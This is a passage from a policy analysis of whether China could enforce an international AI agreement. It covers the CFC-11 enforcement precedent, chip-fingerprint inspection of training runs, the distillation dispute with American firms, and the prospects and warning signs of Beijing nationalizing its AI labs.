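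Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had sent people to ask foam companies what they used. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. One manufacturer said that a local official phoned him before inspections so that he could shut his factory. This is close to what fragmented authoritarianism would predict, because Beijing had banned the gas and a local official was helping a company ignore the ban.

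The environment ministry began a nationwide inspection that summer. It checked more than 1,100 companies and said it had found the gas at only a few. The illegal production it uncovered was much too small to explain the measurements, so either inspectors had missed most of it or producers had already stopped. Officials also tightened checks on factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang fined a foam company and sentenced its manager to ten months in prison.

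In 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions fell 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park's team estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 tonnes less than its annual emissions in 2014–2017.

Beijing's inspections may not be the only reason the violation ended. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related gases, which factories release when they make CFC-11, had begun to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production was therefore probably declining in 2017 and 2018, and some producers may have stopped before Montzka's team published its first results. China was already running a wider campaign against industrial pollution at that time. Still, the violation ended within about two years of becoming an international embarrassment. The central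 government evidently had enough authority to stop small foam factories, but for at least five years it had either not known about the violation or not been interested in stopping it.

### Could outsiders detect forbidden AI training?

The CFC-11 case most closely resembles AI in the motives involved. A developer that broke a limit on training could gain an advantage over competitors that obeyed, just as foam makers saved money by using CFC-11, and a local government could have reasons to overlook the violation. The precedent also suggests that evidence from outside China can prompt Beijing to act against its own companies. A limit on AI training would be easier to enforce in one respect, because only a few dozen organizations can train the largest models, while the foam industry had thousands of small workshops.

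But training a model releases no distinctive gas. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but it does much the same when running models for users. Outsiders could therefore detect a large data centre without knowing whether it is being used for a forbidden training run. Chinese developers also train models in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, so inspectors who visited only China would miss some of the training.

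Violations of an AI agreement would also have to be detected faster. More than five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first published evidence, but a training run takes weeks or months. The atmosphere recovers slowly after illegal production stops, whereas weights that a developer has published cannot be recalled, even if a later inspection finds the violation.

Inspectors would probably have to examine the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly store a short fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched a declared run. If a hidden run used a share *f* of all the chips and inspectors examined *n* of them, the chance of examining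 at least one chip from the hidden run would be

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a country had a million AI chips and a company secretly used 10,000 of them, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from the secret run. Checking 300 chips is practical, but the calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. Smuggled chips would be missing from the list. Huawei would also have to build the feature into its Ascend chips, and Beijing would have to trust that the same feature in Nvidia's chips did not let Americans spy on Chinese data centres. The CAC has already alleged security flaws in Nvidia's H20.

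The largest difference between the CFC-11 case and AI may be Beijing's willingness to enforce an agreement. China gave up very little by closing a few illegal CFC-11 producers, since legal substitutes were available and cheap foam was not a priority for its leaders. AI is a national priority, and the developer breaking the rules might be the country's best. The CFC-11 case is therefore evidence that Beijing can correct a violation it has no reason to protect, but it would be risky to expect Beijing to act as quickly if DeepSeek had trained a forbidden model that outperformed every American one.

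### The dispute over distillation

Even without an agreement in place, governments also disagree about responsibility for what companies do. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, and the technique is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

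On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. China responded but still sent its delegation to New York twelve days later, according to Huxiu. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials at talks in July had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

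The officials' defence does not show that the state directs distillation. Companies have their own reason to do it, since copying a competitor's answers costs far less than discovering how to produce them. When Anthropic made a similar accusation in February 2026, it attributed about 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Differences that large fit separate company projects better than a common plan, although a state could also give different companies different tasks.

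Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. If so, DeepSeek chose the method itself, but partly to meet the state's content rules. That would be a kind of indirect influence that neither government's public position describes.

International law requires more evidence to hold a state responsible than American politicians usually do. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting the conduct as its own, but merely approving of it is not enough, and calling distillation a standard technique sounds like approval. Breaking an American company's terms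 of service does not by itself break an obligation between states, so even if Washington proved that the Chinese state ordered the conduct, it would still need to show that the conduct broke such an obligation.

The dispute is weak evidence of how much control Beijing has, because the state and the companies wanted the same thing. An agreement to stop distillation would put their interests in conflict. American companies could check compliance in their own server logs, which record every query, though Chinese developers can hide behind resellers and false accounts. If traffic from all six companies fell sharply within weeks of an order, that would be good evidence that Beijing could have stopped it earlier. If it fell at the companies that deal most with the CAC but continued through smaller ones or foreign subsidiaries, the problem would more likely be enforcement. Steady traffic would be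 ambiguous, because Beijing might have failed to enforce its order or might never have meant it seriously.

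## Whether Beijing would nationalize its AI labs

Nationalization here means a state takeover of a firm, either by formal ownership or by taking over its main decisions. A government that ran its AI developers would not have to wonder whether they would obey an agreement. As far as outsiders know, Beijing had not nationalized any leading developer by early December 2026. Some forecasters expect it to do so within a few years, while others think Beijing already has most of what a takeover would bring.

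### A forced merger or more steering

The best-known prediction of a state takeover comes from AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, China falls behind because it has too few chips and responds by putting its new ones into a single huge data centre.

In the full text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, nationalization begins in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind its American rival. China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him to act. He first makes AI companies share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent and pool their methods, data and chips. They move to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant,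 which receives more than 80% of China's new AI chips. DeepCent eventually uses about three quarters of the country's AI computing power, but that is only half as much as the leading American company has. China steals an American model to catch up.

Mid-2026 passed without any sign of such a merger, and Kokotajlo's group has acknowledged that this part of the scenario has not come true. The group also estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario described. If political events in China were delayed in the same proportion, the merger would begin between about September 2026 and January 2027, so the prediction may only be late. But the timing of a decision in Beijing does not necessarily depend on how fast AI advances.

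In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. In the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence by ten years. This scenario is a recommendation, so it does not replace the group's earlier prediction about China.

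*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that Beijing has less need than Washington to seize an AI company because it can already influence developers through filing, procurement, data rules, computing power and administrative guidance. The essay also argues that a takeover would be risky, since leading labs depend on elite engineers, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A lab that mainly answered to officials could fall behind even with the best chips in the country. The essay expects the state to instead build a "strategic exoskeleton" of state-owned computing centres, technical standards and government contracts around private firms.

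It lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- One lab or model becomes indispensable and its owner resists official guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious accident or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or large-scale unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
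- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
- Developers use foreign data centres, cloud services or capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, the Cairo Review thinks officials would start with milder steps. They have already taken some of them.

| Step short of ownership | How far it had gone by early December 2026 |
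|---|---|
| Tighter licensing | Ministries had proposed export licences for the largest models |
| More party-state presence inside firms | The national AI fund held a small voting stake in DeepSeek |
| Mandatory government access to models | None known beyond the CAC's tests before launch |
| Control over computing power | Officials approved imports of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| Partnerships with state firms or laboratories | China Mobile and China Telecom had invested in DeepSeek |
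| Limits on foreign access to models | Officials had discussed them, but the October draft exempts apps and APIs |
| Direct instructions | Agencies had told leading firms to refuse American capital without clearance |

Two of the five conditions have been partly met. Chinese developers have used foreign data centres and capital, and Mythos gave American labs a lead in hacking. Beijing responded with steps well short of a takeover, so the Cairo Review's prediction has held up well so far.

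The claim that Beijing would steer its AI labs rather than nationalize them is hard to refute, because almost any measure short of buying the company counts as steering. Yet a state that took all seven steps at once would be making a developer's main decisions, which is nationalization by the definition used here, even if the founder kept every share. The real disagreement with *AI 2027* is about whether Beijing would force rival companies to combine their researchers and chips.

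*China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, considers the related question of what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Mythos. In its harshest scenario, the state keeps the full model for itself, the company sells the public a weakened version, and other developers sign over computing power to the winner. The four writers put the chance of this scenario at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%.

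A partial test came a month later, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had rivalled Mythos on one hacking test. Officials let foreign governments and criminals download a model that China's own security services would presumably have liked to keep to themselves. Officials might treat a stronger model differently.

### Anbang and Tsinghua Unigroup

China has taken over large companies before. The insurer Anbang, which Wu Xiaohui founded in 2004, sold savings products with high returns and spent much of the money on foreign assets, including the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. The authorities detained Wu in June 2017, although he had married into former leader Deng Xiaoping's family. In February 2018 the insurance regulator took control of Anbang, saying its illegal conduct could seriously endanger its ability to pay customers. A state-run rescue fund for the industry put 60.8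 billion yuan (about $9.6 billion) into the company. A court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement.

Officials ran Anbang for two years. They sold assets, paid out about 1.5 trillion yuan on its short-term savings products, and moved the sound businesses into a new insurer called Dajia. This protected customers, but Anbang did not survive. In 2021 the rescue fund tried to sell its stake of nearly 99% in Dajia and found no buyer, so the state was left owning an insurer it did not want after a takeover that was meant to be temporary.

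Tsinghua Unigroup is a closer comparison because it made chips. The state already owned 51% of it through Tsinghua University. But its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, whose own firm held the other 49%, ran the company and borrowed heavily to buy chip companies. In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay a bond of 1.3 billion yuan. The following July a Beijing court accepted a creditor's request to restructure it, and in January 2022 the court approved a 60 billion yuan takeover by a consortium led by two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital. Several of the consortium's backers were state-linked. Zhao publicly opposed the sale. In 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption.

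Unigroup's main businesses kept operating. YMTC, a memory chipmaker that Unigroup helped found in 2016, was selling one of the world's most advanced memory chips by late 2022. So a change of owner does not have to ruin a technology company, but YMTC had its own managers and state investors, and the rescue mostly dealt with debts and leadership at the parent company. Nobody forced YMTC's engineers to merge with a rival's team, whereas *AI 2027* describes AI researchers from rival companies being merged.

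Financial trouble prompted both takeovers, and each followed an existing legal procedure, under insurance rules for Anbang and bankruptcy rules for Unigroup. Neither procedure applies to a solvent developer such as Alibaba. Officials also left Ant and Didi in private hands after punishing them severely. These precedents suggest that a start-up that runs out of money is more likely to be taken over than a successful one. DeepSeek still spends far more than it earns, although its October funding round gave it a large reserve. If the AI boom ended, state funds could become the main owners of several developers because nobody else would pay for them.

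### State laboratories and pooled computing

China's state laboratories give some idea of how a nationalized developer might perform. In June 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. No widely used product followed. The project was more important because of the people who worked on it, including its leader, Tang Jie, who had co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot.

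The city of Beijing and the science ministry also backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes it as a flagship for the state's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work. BIGAI has not made any of China's leading language models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closer to making one, but it built its 2025 scientific model, Intern-S1, on Alibaba's Qwen3.

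This record is only modest evidence against state management, because the state laboratories were also supposed to publish research and train scientists, and they did not risk losing customers if their chatbots were poor. Still, private firms have produced China's leading models even though the laboratories started early and had official support.

Officials have also tried to pool computing power. In 2022 the government approved eight national computing hubs, partly to move work from the crowded east to the west, where electricity is cheaper. Cities then built more data centres than they could fill. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus. In DigiChina's forum on the latest five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China linked American chip controls to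 Beijing's growing interest in using its computing power more efficiently.

One network opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities across about 2,000 kilometres, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl. The post repeats a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data centre. That may be true for jobs that can run separately in different cities, but training one large model is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results. Sending two bytes for each of a trillion parameters over a 400-gigabit-per-second line takes about 40 seconds, and ordinary training repeats such an exchange many thousands of times. Researchers have developed methods that let distant sites exchange results less often, but no leading Chinese model is known to have been trained on this network.

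These networks mostly share capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so they are weak evidence that Beijing could take over the busy clusters of ByteDance and Alibaba and run them as a single system.

### What a takeover would cost

Researchers are the scarcest resource. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang, who gave the 45% estimate, notes that China has few star AI researchers, that they know one another and that many have lived abroad. She thinks officials would have to absorb part of an existing company because they could not staff a secret laboratory from scratch. Travel restrictions make it harder for these researchers to emigrate, so Beijing has less reason to fear an exodus than it did in 2024. But researchers can still resign, or stay in their jobs and do less work.

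A merger would also end the competition among developers. When DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot were unaffected. If a single national project had relied on those chips, the failure could have delayed the whole country's AI development by months.

The computing power is also difficult to combine. Firms use different generations of Nvidia chips alongside chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies. The various chips need different software and do not connect easily, a problem *AI 2027* also mentions. Some of the best chips are in Malaysia and other countries, where Beijing cannot requisition them and a foreign owner might stop renting to a Chinese state project. Provinces that paid for data centres would want something in return for giving them up. The main benefit of a merger would be a larger training run than any one company could carry out,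 and Beijing would probably have to value that very highly to accept these losses.

### War, an accident or an American lead

War is the strongest reason for Beijing to nationalize its AI labs. A 2010 law on national defence mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property with compensation, so officials could take over data centres in an emergency without buying shares in the companies that own them. They would also care less about losing customers and upsetting investors. Such control could end with the war, though governments often keep emergency powers longer than they need them.

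After a major accident, officials would be more likely to halt a company's operations than to take ownership of it. If a Chinese model attacked a power grid, the Cyberspace Administration of China could suspend the developer's service and investigators could detain its managers. The state might keep control if the model was too useful to switch off and too dangerous to leave with the company. Even then, officials might run the company temporarily and then look for a buyer, as they did with the insurer Anbang.

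Scholars disagree most about the effect of an American lead. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie study of policy since 2017, found that Beijing relaxes control when it feels behind. If that pattern holds, a large American lead would bring subsidies and lighter rules. *AI 2027* and the Cairo Review expect a lead to make Beijing tighten control, at least once it looks dangerous. Irene Zhang's historical example supports them. When China feared American nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, it built its own bomb in a secret state programme.

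The two patterns may apply to different kinds of threat. After ChatGPT appeared, China was behind in a commercial product, and private companies were the obvious way to catch up. A model that could disable China's military networks would be a security threat, and the leadership has been much less patient with such threats. But a takeover today would disrupt the only organizations in the country that have come close to the American frontier in AI, whereas in the 1950s China had no private nuclear companies to damage.

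Whether Beijing would nationalize its AI labs also depends heavily on whether China's leaders want AGI for its own sake. The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI was a top priority within an increasingly centralized planning system. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic about how committed policymakers are. AI Plus supports the sceptic's view, because spreading AI through the economy depends more on having many competing suppliers than on one secret project.

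American policy could change Beijing's position on nationalizing its AI labs. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models as proof that Washington will not let a company refuse its demands. Each government may then mistake the other's partial controls over AI companies for preparations for war and tighten its own controls.

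In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing buying shares in American labs, while China's national AI fund was negotiating with DeepSeek. Angela Huyue Zhang argued in The Wire China that the two plans had different purposes. She thought China's fund wanted DeepSeek to design its models for Chinese chips, so that other companies would build on those chips too. If she is right, the fund's investment is not a first step towards a takeover, because the strategy depends on many firms adopting the same hardware.

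Military work could give the state a stronger reason to demand control. The Cairo Review states that there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the US government listed some Chinese technology companies as military-linked in June 2026. The law behind that list also covers some firms with research ties to the MIIT, so a listing does not prove that a company builds weapons. Chinese forces can use open-weight models without the developer's help. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused a military request, so it is unclear how Beijing would respond if one did.

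### Signs of an approaching takeover

An order for rivals to share unpublished research would be one of the clearest early signs of nationalization. Companies sometimes cooperate, but Moonshot would not willingly give DeepSeek its best training methods. Nationalization in *AI 2027* starts with such an order, and officials could issue one long before they took any company's shares.

The allocation of chips would be easier to observe. In 2026 officials rationed H200s about equally among several large companies rather than concentrating them in one. If one project began to receive most of the imported chips and most of Huawei's output, other developers would run short. Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, so they would struggle to hide a serious shortage from investors for long. A new giant data centre would be weaker evidence, since a prosperous company might build one for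 itself.

Outsiders could also watch the researchers. Ordinary hiring moves a few people at a time, and the company that loses them usually tries to replace them. If well-known researchers from several competitors stopped publishing within a few months and moved to the same city, the state would be a likely cause.

A change in voting rights at DeepSeek would help show whether the state was taking control. If Liang Wenfeng gave up control of the company without a financial crisis, or if officials chose his successor, the change would be hard to explain as a normal investment. A cancelled share listing would be weaker evidence, because companies postpone listings for many reasons.

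Beijing might also change the law to prepare for a takeover. A rule letting a regulator appoint an AI developer's managers, as the insurance regulator did at Anbang, would remove one of the main obstacles to taking over a solvent company. Requiring developers to give the state exclusive use of new models, as in ChinaTalk's harshest scenario, would be almost as serious.

A secret programme could avoid some of these signs. Outsiders do not know how much AI computing power China has, so officials could hide a cluster among ordinary data centres. They would find it harder to hide the disappearance of several dozen researchers, because colleagues, competitors and former classmates follow their work.
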